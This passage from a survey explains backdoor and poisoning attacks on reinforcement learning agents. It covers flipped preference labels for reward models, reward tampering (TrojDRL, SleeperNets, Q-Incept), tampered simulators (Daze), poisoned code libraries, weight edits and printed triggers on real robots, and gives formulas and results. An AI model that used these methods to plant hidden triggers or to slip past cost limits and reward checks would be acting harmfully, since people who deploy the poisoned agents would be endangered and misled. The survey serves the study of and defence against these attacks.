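The attacked agent's reward soon fell below that of an agent trained normally and stayed there. Behzadan and Munir give this result only as a graph, and they measured it while the attack was still running. Some of the losses may therefore have come from altered frames causing immediate wrong moves, as in a test-time attack. A test on clean frames after training would have separated this effect from damage to the learned policy. They suggest that an attacker could target a physical system by rearranging objects or using a laser pointer, but they tested neither.

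### When the reward comes from human preferences

The attacks described so far assume that the true reward comes from a formula or the score of a game. For many tasks, nobody can write such a formula. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then supplies the rewards for training the language model by reinforcement learning. The same approach could work for driving, with people comparing two clips of a car at a junction.

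The usual way to train a reward model R assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose 95% of honest labels rank a clip of a car braking at a stop sign above one of a car driving through. The reward model then learns to score braking about 2.9 higher. If an attacker reverses a random share f of these labels, the share that ranks braking higher falls to 0.95 − 0.9f. Once f exceeds one half, the reward model scores driving through higher.

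If stop-sign comparisons make up 1% of the data, reversing half of them changes only 0.5% of all labels. The attacker may need even fewer reversals, because developers might add a separate reward of 1 for not losing time. Driving through then becomes the better choice once the learned reward difference between stopping and driving through falls below 1. This takes reversed labels in about 24% of the stop-sign comparisons, or 0.24% of the whole dataset.

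Once the reward model has learned the wrong preference, the attacker doesn't need to do anything more. The agent receives exactly the rewards that the model produces, so a check for tampering between the two would find nothing. Checking the reward model's average accuracy would help little, because reversing all its answers on 1% of the comparisons lowers that average by only about 0.9 percentage points. Developers would have to test the stop-sign comparisons separately, using labels they trust.

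Systems that learn from their users are open to a simpler version of this attack. Zhang, Ma and colleagues describe a chatbot that treats the mood of a reply as its reward. A hostile user who answers a friendly greeting with anger teaches the chatbot that greetings are bad. Their real example is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay was not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much hostile feedback such an attack needs. Autonomous driving would face an equivalent risk if a company used ratings from passengers or safety drivers as rewards, or to train a model that judges driving.

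## Planting a backdoor through rewards

To plant a backdoor in the stop-sign agent, an attacker would give the bonus for continuing only when the sign has a yellow note on it. BadNets did something similar with labels. Rewards are harder to use because an agent also learns from what happens after it acts, and running a stop sign sometimes causes a crash.

### The attacker's two aims

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write the attacker's aims as two averages over the states s of the environment:

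attack success: maximise the average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

stealth: minimise the average of |V(s; π⁺) − V(s; π)|

Here π⁺ is the poisoned policy, π is a policy trained the same way without poisoning, a⁺ is the target action, and δ(s) is the state s with the trigger added. V is the expected return from a state in the original environment, without triggers. In the stop-sign example, a perfect backdoor leaves V at −1 for ordinary stop signs and 0 for speed limit signs. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) also accepts an action close to the target.

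To measure the attack success rate, Rathbun and colleagues run a normal episode, add the trigger to every recorded observation and calculate how likely the agent is to choose the target action each time. The rate doesn't measure harm. If the agent continues past a speed limit sign with a note on it, the attack counts as a success, even though continuing is the right action.

An earlier definition, from *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), does include harm. Without the trigger, the poisoned agent must earn about as much reward as a normal one, and with the trigger it must earn as little as possible. A normal agent must earn about the same either way. This last condition separates a backdoor from a test-time attack, because a yellow note that also confused a normal agent would not meet it.

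### TrojDRL: fixed rewards in Atari games

TrojDRL was one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. The trigger is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of the game screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamps the patch on the agent's observation and replaces the reward:

reward = +1 if the agent takes the target action, −1 if it takes any other action

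The penalty matters as much as the bonus. The victim is an actor-critic agent, which compares each action with the average for that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The agent makes an action more likely if the action's advantage A is positive. Suppose the agent currently takes the target action half the time when it observes the patch, and nothing else affects its return. The average return is then 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. If every action earned +1, the average return would be 1 and every action's advantage would be 0.

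Kiourti and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of access. The strong attacker runs the training for a customer and can change observations, actions and rewards. It forces the agent to take the target action in half of the stamped states and a different action in the other half, so that the agent receives both rewards. The weak attacker supplies a tampered environment and can change only observations and rewards, so it has to wait for the agent to try the target action. Neither attacker can change the learning algorithm or the network's design.

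The six games were Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The targeted attack needed to alter as few as 20,000 of 80 million states, or 0.025%. The poisoned agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present, and scored about as well as normal agents when it was absent.

The researchers also tried an untargeted attack, in which the attacker forces a random action in each stamped state and always rewards it with +1. This took more altered states. For Breakout, they counted how many consecutive states passed before each agent lost a life:

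| Breakout agent | Average states survived, trigger always present | Average states survived, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker, target action | 24 | 660 |
| Weak attacker, target action | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| No attack | 723 | 613 |

About 20 states pass between two hits of the ball in Breakout, so the poisoned agents typically missed the next ball or the one after. The differences in the last column are small compared with the variation between games. The weak attacker did almost as well as the strong one, which suggests that forcing the agent's actions adds little in a game with only four actions, since an agent that is still exploring will soon try the target action by itself.

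### Why fixed rewards can fail

In Breakout, one wrong move seldom costs much. At a stop sign it may cost 100. If the attacker uses the TrojDRL rewards on a stop sign with a yellow note and leaves the crash penalty alone, the values are:

Q(stop with note, continue) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × −100) = −8

Q(stop with note, brake) = −1

The agent still brakes, so the backdoor fails. If the attacker rewards continuing with +c and braking with −c, continuing is worth c − 9 and braking is worth −c, so c must exceed 4.5 for the backdoor to work. If the crash penalty were 1,000 instead of 100, c would have to exceed 45.

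A larger c does not always solve the problem. Rathbun and colleagues built a small environment in which avoiding the target action keeps the agent alive to collect the attacker's bonuses in later states. Raising c therefore also increases the return from avoiding the target action, and if the agent gives future rewards enough weight, no value of c makes the target action the better choice.

In another of their examples, the bonuses damage clean performance. An agent can reach its goal by a short route or a long one, and the long route passes through more states where it might receive a bonus. The agent learns to take the long route, even without the trigger, once the discount exceeds 1 minus the poisoning rate. At a discount of 0.99, this happens only if the attacker alters more than 1% of states, so a low poisoning rate avoids this particular problem.

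The weak version of TrojDRL had the same conflict on the Car Racing game. With c at 5, the attack succeeded 18.1% of the time and the agent kept 96.2% of its normal return. With c at 10, the success rate rose to 73.0%, but the agent kept only 26.6% of its normal return, a drop any developer would notice.

### SleeperNets: cancelling the future

SleeperNets changes the reward by a different amount in each state, so that the consequences of an action no longer matter when the trigger is present. If r is the original reward and s′ is the next state, the altered reward R′ is:

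| Present state | Next state | Altered reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | r |
| Normal | With trigger | r − γV(s′) + γV(s′ without the trigger) |
| With trigger | Either | 1 − γV(s′) for the target action, −γV(s′) for any other |

The last row plants the backdoor. The agent adds γV(s′) to its reward when it works out the value of an action, and the attacker has already subtracted the same amount:

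Q(s with trigger, a) = R′ + γV(s′) = 1 for the target action, 0 for any other

At a stop sign with a note, continuing leads to a state worth −100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The attacker therefore gives a reward of 1 + 90 = 91 before a crash and 1 otherwise, an average of 10. Crashes reduce the expected return by 9, so continuing is worth 10 − 9 = 1, while braking is worth 0. Multiplying the crash penalty by ten would change the attacker's rewards but not these two values.

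The change in the middle row protects clean performance. A stop sign with a note is now worth 1 to the agent and an ordinary stop sign is worth −1, so without this change the agent would learn to prefer roads with notes on their signs. The attacker lowers the reward on the step before a sign with a note by 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. From that step, the sign is then worth −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9, the same as an ordinary stop sign one step away.

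Rathbun and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. In normal states, a policy is optimal under the altered rewards if and only if it is optimal under the original ones. An agent that maximises its return therefore achieves both of the attacker's aims. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally, that the attacker knows V exactly and that training produces an optimal policy.

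A real attacker has to estimate V. SleeperNets waits until an episode ends, selects random steps and adds up the discounted rewards that the agent actually received after each one. It then stamps the trigger on the recorded observation and changes two rewards:

rₜ ← ±c − αγV̂(sₜ₊₁)

rₜ₋₁ ← rₜ₋₁ − γrₜ + γV̂(sₜ)

V̂ is the value estimate, the sign of c depends on whether the agent took the target action, and α sets how much of the future reward to cancel. The attacker needs access to the training computer to read each finished episode and alter its observations and rewards. It doesn't need to change actions or know the policy's parameters.

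The researchers trained PPO agents on six tasks and compared SleeperNets with the weak version of TrojDRL. Clean return is a percentage of what an unpoisoned agent earned, capped at 100%:

| Task and target action | Poisoning budget | SleeperNets: success, clean return | TrojDRL: success, clean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge, merge right | 0.5% | 100%, 99.0% | 57.2%, 91.4% |
| Car Racing, turn right | 0.5% | 100%, 97.0% | 73.0%, 26.6% |
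| Safety Car, accelerate | 0.5% | 100%, 96.5% | 86.7%, 81.3% |
| Breakout, move right | 0.03% | 100%, 100% | 99.8%, 97.7% |
| Qbert, move right | 0.03% | 100%, 100% | 98.4%, 100% |
| Bitcoin trading, bet on a fall | 0.005% | 100%, 100% | 97.5%, 100% |

These results use the best settings for each attack and are averaged over three training runs. The attacker altered data only while the success rate was below 100%, so the share altered could be much smaller than the budget, down to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading.

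Highway Merge is the closest of these tasks to road traffic, though it has no road signs. The agent sees small grey images of a motorway and should move left to make room for a joining vehicle. The trigger is a checkerboard of 6 by 6 pixels that the attacker digitally adds to the image. It makes the agent merge right, which can cause a collision.

Cancelling the future return made a large difference in Car Racing. With c at 10, the attack's success rate was 22.3% with no cancellation, 73.7% with half and 100% with full cancellation. In Highway Merge, however, the attack also worked without cancellation when c was 30 or more. Its advantage over TrojDRL there presumably came from correcting the preceding reward, which TrojDRL does not do.

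### Q-Incept: staying within normal rewards

A reward of 91 for running a stop sign is easy to spot in an environment where every normal reward is zero or negative. In Qbert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Developers often clip rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable, which also removes most of the tampering.

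The same three researchers examined this weakness in a later paper, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. A version of their example shows the problem. Suppose a car earns 1 for every step it stays on the road from the next step onward, and the target action ends the drive at once. With a discount of 0.9, staying on the road is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. SleeperNets would have to give a reward of −9 for staying on the road, but clipping raises that to 0. The most the attacker can then do is pay 1 for the target action and 0 for the alternative:

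Q(target action) = 1

Q(stay on the road) = 0 + 9 = 9

Forcing the agent to take the target action more often would not help, because the agent would only learn more accurately how bad the action is. The stop-sign example is easier to attack within its normal reward range, which runs from −100 to 0, because harsh natural penalties give an attacker a wider choice of rewards. The attacker can give 0 for continuing and −100 for braking, which makes continuing worth −9 and braking worth −100.

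The new attack, Q-Incept, changes the record of what the agent did. Suppose the agent brakes at a stop sign and crosses the junction safely. After the episode, the attacker adds a yellow note to the recorded image and changes the recorded action from "brake" to "continue". The agent then learns from a false record in which it continued past a sign with a note and nothing bad happened. In the example of the car that must stay on the road, the target action appears to earn 1 now and 9 later, for a total of 10, which is more than 9.

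The attacker trains a separate deep Q-learning network on the agent's experience to estimate how good each recorded action was compared with the agent's average. Steps with unusually good or bad actions are the most likely to be altered, in this way:

1. Add the trigger to the recorded observation.
2. If the action was better than average, replace it with the target action.
3. Set the reward to the highest value seen so far if the recorded action is now the target action, and to the lowest if it is not.
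4. Adjust the preceding reward to offset the change, without leaving the normal range.

Rathbun and colleagues proved guarantees like those for SleeperNets, but with bounded rewards. The proof describes an environment that carries out the best action whenever the agent chooses the target action in a triggered state. Q-Incept only imitates this by using estimated Q-values to edit records. The attack needs the same access to the training computer as SleeperNets, plus the ability to change recorded actions.

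With all three attacks confined to normal rewards, these were the results for PPO agents over five training runs:

| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | Clean return with Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 18,381 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 392.3 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 583.0 |
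| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 460.8 |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 12.00 |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% | −45.49 |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 14.85 |

Without the false actions, Q-Incept succeeded less than 5% of the time on CAGE-2, so they account for most of its effect there.

The driving task was the hardest to attack. SleeperNets had reached 100% attack success in Highway Merge by altering at most 0.5% of steps, but with bounded rewards it reached only 1.5% while altering 10% of steps. Q-Incept did much better at the same rate of alteration, though its results varied widely between training runs. The agent's clean return was about 2% lower under Q-Incept than under the other two attacks, which had hardly affected the agent. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the task is difficult to attack because its rewards are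 never negative, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, and because a crash ends the episode and all further rewards. A developer could deliberately choose rewards with these properties.

### Triggers that occur naturally

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, planted backdoors in agents in three environments, using triggers that belong to the data an agent normally encounters, unlike a checkerboard in the corner of an image, which looks out of place. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) gives the example of an unusual arrangement of traffic lights and road markings that imitates a nonexistent traffic rule. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a patch, from sequential ones, such as a series of actions over four time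 steps.

Natural triggers are harder to see but also harder to plant, because the agent encounters some of them with honest rewards. Suppose the attacker alters a share w of all the stop signs with notes that the agent meets in training, using the SleeperNets rewards, and the agent averages over everything it experiences:

Q(stop with note, continue) = w − 9(1 − w)

Q(stop with note, brake) = −(1 − w)

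Continuing is better only if w exceeds 8/9, so the attacker would have to alter about 89% of the notes, which is easy if notes are rare but hard if they are common. A common trigger would also set off the backdoor during ordinary testing.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, included Ashcraft and Karra's method in a comparison of six attacks. The table gives the results for PPO agents on five of their nine tasks, with success rate first and clean performance second. Clean performance runs from 0% for the worst return seen on the task to 100% for the best:

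| Task | TrojDRL | Natural trigger | TooBadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 95.5%, 98.4% | 95.7%, 99.9% | 99.99%, 100% |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 51.4%, 100% | 49.9%, 100% | 94.8%, 94.4% |
| LunarLander | 34.0%, 99.0% | 80.7%, 60.0% | 86.6%, 94.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 69.0%, 96.8% | 0.03%, 100% | 94.8%, 89.4% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 98.7%, 60.6% | 1.8%, 94.2% | 98.3%, 94.1% |

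The natural trigger hardly worked on the two walking robots. The team that ran the comparison was promoting a rival attack, so it may not have found the best settings for the natural trigger.

### Optimising the trigger

TooBadRL calculates which trigger to use. In its nine tasks, the agent observes a short list of numbers, such as angles and speeds, and the trigger sets one or more of them to a particular value. The attacker makes three choices.

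The attack begins only after the agent has stopped improving at its proper task, which a statistical test determines by comparing its latest scores with earlier ones. When the researchers attacked the Hopper agent from the start of training, it never learned to hop. The attacker then selects the number that most influences the policy, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Finally, a search finds the value v that makes the target action most likely:

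maximise over v: π(a⁺ | s with the chosen number set to v)

During the rest of training, the attacker inserts this trigger, sometimes forces the target action, and replaces the reward for that action with a large positive one. The attacker adjusts the poisoning rate during training, inserting the trigger more often when the attack's success rate is low and less often when clean performance suffers.

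The choice of value mattered greatly. Li, Zhang and colleagues score each attack by the harmonic mean of its success rate and clean performance. On Hopper, the score was 0.98 with the optimised value, 0.73 with the midpoint of the normal range and 0.16 with a random value. The trigger also has to be fairly exact. Random errors of up to 0.05 in the search lowered the score on four tasks to between 0.83 and 0.86, and errors of up to 0.10 lowered it to about 0.2 or less in several. An attacker who had to create the trigger in front of a real sensor might not achieve that precision.

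Across the nine tasks, PPO agents took the target action in 87% to 100% of cases, while agents trained with A2C, an older actor-critic algorithm, did so in 54% to 74%. TooBadRL had the best combined score, averaged over three learning algorithms, on every task, but its lead was less than half a percentage point on three of them. The runner-up on those three was usually *UNIDOOR* (2025), which adapts its rewards during training and can plant several triggers, each with its own target action.

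Li, Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't know the structure of the agent's network. However, their search for v follows the gradient of the policy, which requires the network or a close copy of it. They also search for a value to which the agent already tends to respond with the target action. Some of the measured success may therefore come from a test-time attack that would work on an unpoisoned agent, which the third condition of Kiourti and colleagues was meant to exclude.

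*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research on these backdoors is done in simulation and assumes that attackers can reliably control what the agent observes. A printed patch can change a robot's camera image, but the robot's laser and position readings keep changing in ways the attacker cannot control.

### Backdoors in agents trained to be safe

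Some developers keep safety separate from the reward. The agent maximises its return but must also keep a second total, the cost, below a limit:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ κ

A car might earn rewards for reaching its destination quickly and incur costs for entering dangerous areas, with a limit on the total cost. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes such an agent ignore the limit. They left the rewards unchanged, but their attacker controls the whole training process and gives the finished policy to the user.

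The attacker first trains two ordinary policies, one that respects the cost limit and one that pursues only reward. The backdoored policy then learns to copy one and avoid the other:

loss = λ · J(π(s), action to copy) − (1 − λ) · J(π(s), action to avoid)

J is large when the policy's action differs from the one given, and λ balances the two terms. The policy copies the safe action and avoids the unsafe one when the trigger is absent, and does the opposite when it is present. This is closer to behaviour cloning than to learning from rewards, because the attacker supplies the actions.

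The trigger is an arrangement of five vases that are already part of the simulated world, one in the centre and one on each side. The attacker can set it off by moving objects, without touching the agent's sensors or software. In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazards, with a cost limit of 25. These are the averages over 100 episodes when the attacker used the trigger in one training episode after every ten normal ones, or about 9% of episodes:

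| Safe training method | Unpoisoned agent: reward, cost | Poisoned, no trigger: reward, cost | Poisoned, with trigger: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 15.3, 32.2 | 15.0, 21.1 | 21.0, 32.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 21.6, 22.6 | 17.5, 18.6 | 26.5, 37.8 |
| RCPO | 19.2, 20.1 | 18.0, 16.3 | 24.7, 41.9 |

With the trigger, the car earned more reward and exceeded the cost limit. A developer who monitored only the reward would think the car was driving better. Moving the vases did not raise the cost for unpoisoned agents, so the backdoor caused the difference.

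Without the trigger, the poisoned agents had lower average costs than the unpoisoned ones, and the first poisoned agent stayed within a limit that its unpoisoned counterpart exceeded. An ordinary safety test could therefore favour the poisoned policy. However, costs varied widely between episodes, and the averages do not show that every triggered drive was unsafe.

Guo and colleagues tried the attack with three simulated bodies, the three training methods and five trigger frequencies. In 40 of the 45 combinations, the average cost exceeded the limit only when the trigger was present, and the reward did not fall. All five failures came at the two lowest frequencies, where about one episode in 21 or 26 contained the trigger. PNAct therefore needed far more poisoned training than the attacks that alter rewards, but an attacker who runs the whole training process can easily provide it.

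## Backdoors from simulators and software components, and tests on robots

A developer who trains a driving agent in-house avoids the risk of a dishonest training service, but still uses other people's software. The simulator may come from one supplier, the learning code from a public library and the starting policy from a download site. An attacker who tampers with only one of these has less access than the attackers in SleeperNets or PNAct, and needs another way to plant a backdoor.

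TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all alter the agent's rewards, which a simulator supplier often cannot do. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two common robotics simulators, take in an action and return the next state, and the developer's own code calculates the reward from that state. The supplier can't read or change the reward, and doesn't know what task the customer is training for. A SleeperNets attacker can also wait until an episode ends before choosing which steps to alter, while a simulator has to respond at every step.

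The supplier does control what the agent observes and what happens after it acts. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Oprea, Amato and Wo Wei Lin show that this control is enough to plant a backdoor, using an attack they call Daze.

### How Daze works

Most of the time, the tampered simulator behaves normally. At a small share of steps it adds the trigger to the observation, and its next response depends on what the agent does:

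- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same observation without the trigger and lets the agent choose again.
- If the agent does anything else, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps, whatever the agent chooses. It also marks the observations during those steps, for example with noise, so that the agent can learn to recognise this "dazed" condition.

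The developer's reward code scores what happens in the simulated world. When the agent ignores the trigger, its actions become random and usually go badly, so the unaltered reward code penalizes it.

In the stop-sign example, the trigger is the yellow note and the target action is to continue. If the simulator carries out one random action, with equal chances of braking and continuing, the values are:

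| Observation | Agent's action | Simulator's response | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with note | Continue | Shows the sign without the note, and the agent brakes | −1 |
| Stop sign with note | Brake | Brakes or continues at random | −5 |
| Speed limit sign with note | Continue | Shows the sign without the note, and the agent continues | 0 |
| Speed limit sign with note | Brake | Brakes or continues at random | −0.5 |

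The −5 is the average of −1 for braking and −9 for continuing. The −1 is approximate, because the agent makes its second choice one step later and the discount shrinks the penalty to about 0.9. With either value, the agent learns to continue whenever it observes a note. It never learns that continuing at such a stop sign is dangerous, because the simulator always prevents it from continuing there. On a real road nothing intercepts the action, so the car drives past the sign and loses 9 on average.

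A harsher crash penalty makes this attack stronger. If the penalty were 1,000 instead of 100, continuing at a stop sign would be worth −90 and a random action −45.5, while obeying the trigger would still be worth about −1. TrojDRL's fixed rewards would then fail.

Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems about an agent that learns perfectly in the tampered simulator. The first is that its policy always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and the second is that this policy is also optimal in the original environment without triggers. The second follows largely from the first, because an agent that always takes the target action when triggered never enters the dazed condition. The rest of its experience is therefore the same as in an untampered simulator.

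The proofs assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. Driving mostly fits this assumption, but not at a fork where two roads to the destination are equally long. The researchers argue that the attack should still work in such cases, as long as the agent may soon reach a state where random actions do harm. The proofs also require that the trigger never occurs naturally, as do the proofs for SleeperNets.

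An attacker could disguise Daze's marked images and random actions as domain randomisation, which they closely resemble. In this common practice, developers add noise to a simulator's images and actions so that the agent can cope with the real world.

### Results in simulation

The researchers trained PPO agents on three standard MuJoCo tasks and two robot tasks of their own, with the trigger at 1% of steps. All five have continuous actions, such as motor forces or wheel speeds. An attack succeeded if every component of the agent's action was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each cell gives the success rate and then the clean return:

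| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Clean return without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 92.4%, 1,628 | 20.3%, 604 | 3.3%, 1,511 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 94.1%, 2,322 | 25.6%, 985 | 7.5%, 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 98.5%, −5.1 | 65.5%, −15.8 | 0.0%, −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (wheeled robots) | 92.3%, 227 | 65.5%, 224 | 99.8%, 159 | 238 |
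| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 93.2%, 393 | 5.4%, 375 | 74.5%, 404 | 441 |

Daze reduced the Half Cheetah agent's return by about 6% and the Waiter agent's by about 11%, while the Hopper and Reacher agents lost no return. SleeperNets had a higher success rate than Daze on Intersection, but the agent's lower return would probably have revealed the attack.

The comparison favours Daze in some respects. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for a short list of separate actions, and the researchers had to adapt them to continuous ones. Their poor results may reflect this adaptation more than the need for reward access. Daze also disturbs more steps than its 1% poisoning rate suggests. The Half Cheetah agent spent another 2.0% of its training in the dazed condition, and the Intersection agent 2.3%. The researchers say higher poisoning rates did not help the other attacks. In the three MuJoCo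 tasks, the trigger was an extra number in the observation, which is far easier to detect than a mark in a camera image.

Daze no longer had an advantage on four Atari games, which have discrete actions. With the trigger at 0.3% of steps, it succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.2% to 100% for Q-Incept and 100% for SleeperNets. Matching these attacks without any access to rewards is a strong result, especially as SleeperNets could use rewards outside the normal range.

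The length of the punishment affected the attack's success more than how often the trigger appeared. On Hopper, the punishment is a number of random steps proportional to the distance between the agent's action and the target, multiplied by a factor k. At a 1% poisoning rate, the success rate was 40.3% with k at 1, 69.9% at 4 and 95.6% at 16. With k at 8, the success rate was still 86.9% when the poisoning rate was reduced to 0.25%. The highest settings, a 2% poisoning rate and k at 16, reduced the agent's clean return by about a third.

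Daze also worked on agents trained with other algorithms, which matters because a supplier cannot know which algorithm customers will use. Against TD3, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on the MuJoCo tasks. The researchers suggest that such an agent learns to avoid the dazed condition faster because the low value of a dazed state lowers the estimated value of the action that led to it. Against deep Q-learning on Breakout, the success rate was 74.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and 90.1% at 1%.

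### Tampering with the experience buffer or the finished weights

Other parts of the software give an attacker different kinds of access. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) introduces one attack on a code library and another on finished policies.

The first, TrojanentRL, targets the rollout buffer, the code that holds an agent's recent observations, actions and rewards until the learning algorithm uses them. The attacker publishes a version of the buffer that checks each image for a patch of white pixels in the corner. When the patch is present, the buffer changes the stored experience so that the target action appears to earn a high reward. This affects the agent much as TrojDRL does, but the attacker never accesses the developer's own code or computer.

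This backdoor can return even if the developer discards the policy, redesigns the network and trains again, because training with the tampered buffer produces the same behaviour in the new policy. To remove the source of the backdoor, the developer has to replace the buffer.

InfrectroRL needs no access to training. The attacker takes a trained policy and edits a small number of its weights so that a chain of neurons, one in each layer, responds to the trigger and pushes the network towards the target action. The edit takes minutes of computing and requires no training data. The attacker can then upload the edited policy to a public site under a name close to the original. The result is the same kind of hidden behaviour that poisoning produces, although the attack is not strictly poisoning. Training a new policy from scratch would remove this backdoor, but would not remove one planted through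 the tampered buffer.

Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games. The table gives the success rate first, then the score without the trigger as a percentage of an honest agent's score:

| Game | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.2%, 100% | 99.3%, 100% | 98.9%, 98.7% |
| Breakout | 29.9%, 97.8% | 99.9%, 100% | 26.9%, 94.9% |
| Qbert | 31.3%, 89.5% | 100%, 85.2% | 32.9%, 78.0% |
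| Space Invaders | 23.5%, 98.0% | 100%, 100% | 26.8%, 95.5% |
| Seaquest | 96.7%, 75.8% | 100%, 87.3% | 99.5%, 76.2% |
| Beam Rider | 100%, 91.3% | 100%, 94.4% | 100%, 90.0% |

TrojanentRL's results are close to TrojDRL's, as expected, because both attacks change the same things. However, TrojDRL's success rates on Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders are far below those that Kiourti and colleagues reported. The gap may come from differences in how the two teams trained the agents or counted successes, so the low rates here are not a reliable estimate of what a tampered buffer can do.

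The researchers cite real incidents in other software to argue that such attacks are practical. In one, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public index of Python packages, and it reached users of test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. This shows that attackers can get hostile code into machine learning tools, but the incident did not involve a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent.

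Some developers also train their agents alongside agents from other suppliers. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes an attack in which the supplied agent takes only legitimate actions in the shared environment, and the victim learns the backdoor from these interactions. The ICML 2026 version reports a peak success rate above 90% with 3% of the data corrupted, and an 80% fall in the victim's return. Driving simulators could be open to a similar attack, because an agent has to practise among other simulated cars, whose drivers may come from an outside supplier.

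### A robot that drives into a junction

Rathbun and colleagues moved their two robot policies from the simulator to real machines. In the Intersection task, the agent controls a Turtlebot2, a small wheeled research robot, and must let another robot cross first. It earns rewards for progress and for reaching the far side. It loses 100 for a collision and 5 for each step it spends in the junction before the other robot has crossed. The trigger is a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling, and the target action is to accelerate straight ahead.

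Without the foam, the real robot waited for the other one, then crossed. With the foam in view, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. In Waiter, a larger robot had to carry a red ball on a plate to a table three metres away. When the foam was in view, it spun to the left, ran into a wall and dropped the ball.

Of the reinforcement learning experiments on real hardware, the Intersection task is closest to the stop-sign example. The agent had learned to wait at a junction, but a backdoor made it drive on when a trigger appeared. However, the success rates for these tasks come from the simulator. For the real robots, the researchers provide videos and plots of speed in runs with and without the trigger. These show that the backdoor can work on a real machine, but not how often it does.

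### Printed patches and safety controllers

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, measured success rates on a real robot. Their attack, DGBA, addresses a problem that does not arise in most simulations. A robot seldom carries out its policy's commands directly, because a safety controller first limits speed, smooths sudden movements and tries to prevent collisions, so a backdoor that commands violent movements may have little effect.

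The robot was a TurtleBot3 Burger that had to reach a goal indoors while avoiding stationary obstacles. Its policy received a colour image and 36 distance readings from a lidar. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which changed the image but not the lidar readings.

To make the trigger work in varied conditions, Huang and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce many versions of the patch that suited the scene. They also changed each patch's size, angle, brightness and colour during training, and randomly covered part of it. They inserted patches at the 5% of steps with the largest advantage, positive or negative, since these influence the policy most. After training, they printed one patch and placed it in front of an obstacle. The target behaviour was to turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop.

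They compared the attack with TrojDRL, SleeperNets and BadRL, an attack that also concentrates on the most influential states. All four used the same poisoning rate, and the safety controller stayed on. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without the patch, followed by the share in which it did what the attacker wanted with the patch present:

| Attack | PPO policy | TRPO policy |
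|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1%, – | 93.4%, – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6%, 34.5% | 82.5%, 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3%, 57.0% | 88.2%, 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7%, 21.3% | 87.9%, 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1%, 83.5% | 90.7%, 76.3% |

DGBA's success rate against PPO fell to 43.4% when training used a single fixed patch instead of generated ones. It was 56.7% without the changes in size and lighting, and 51.6% when the poisoned steps were chosen at random. Raising the poisoning rate to 15% increased the success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of clean runs.

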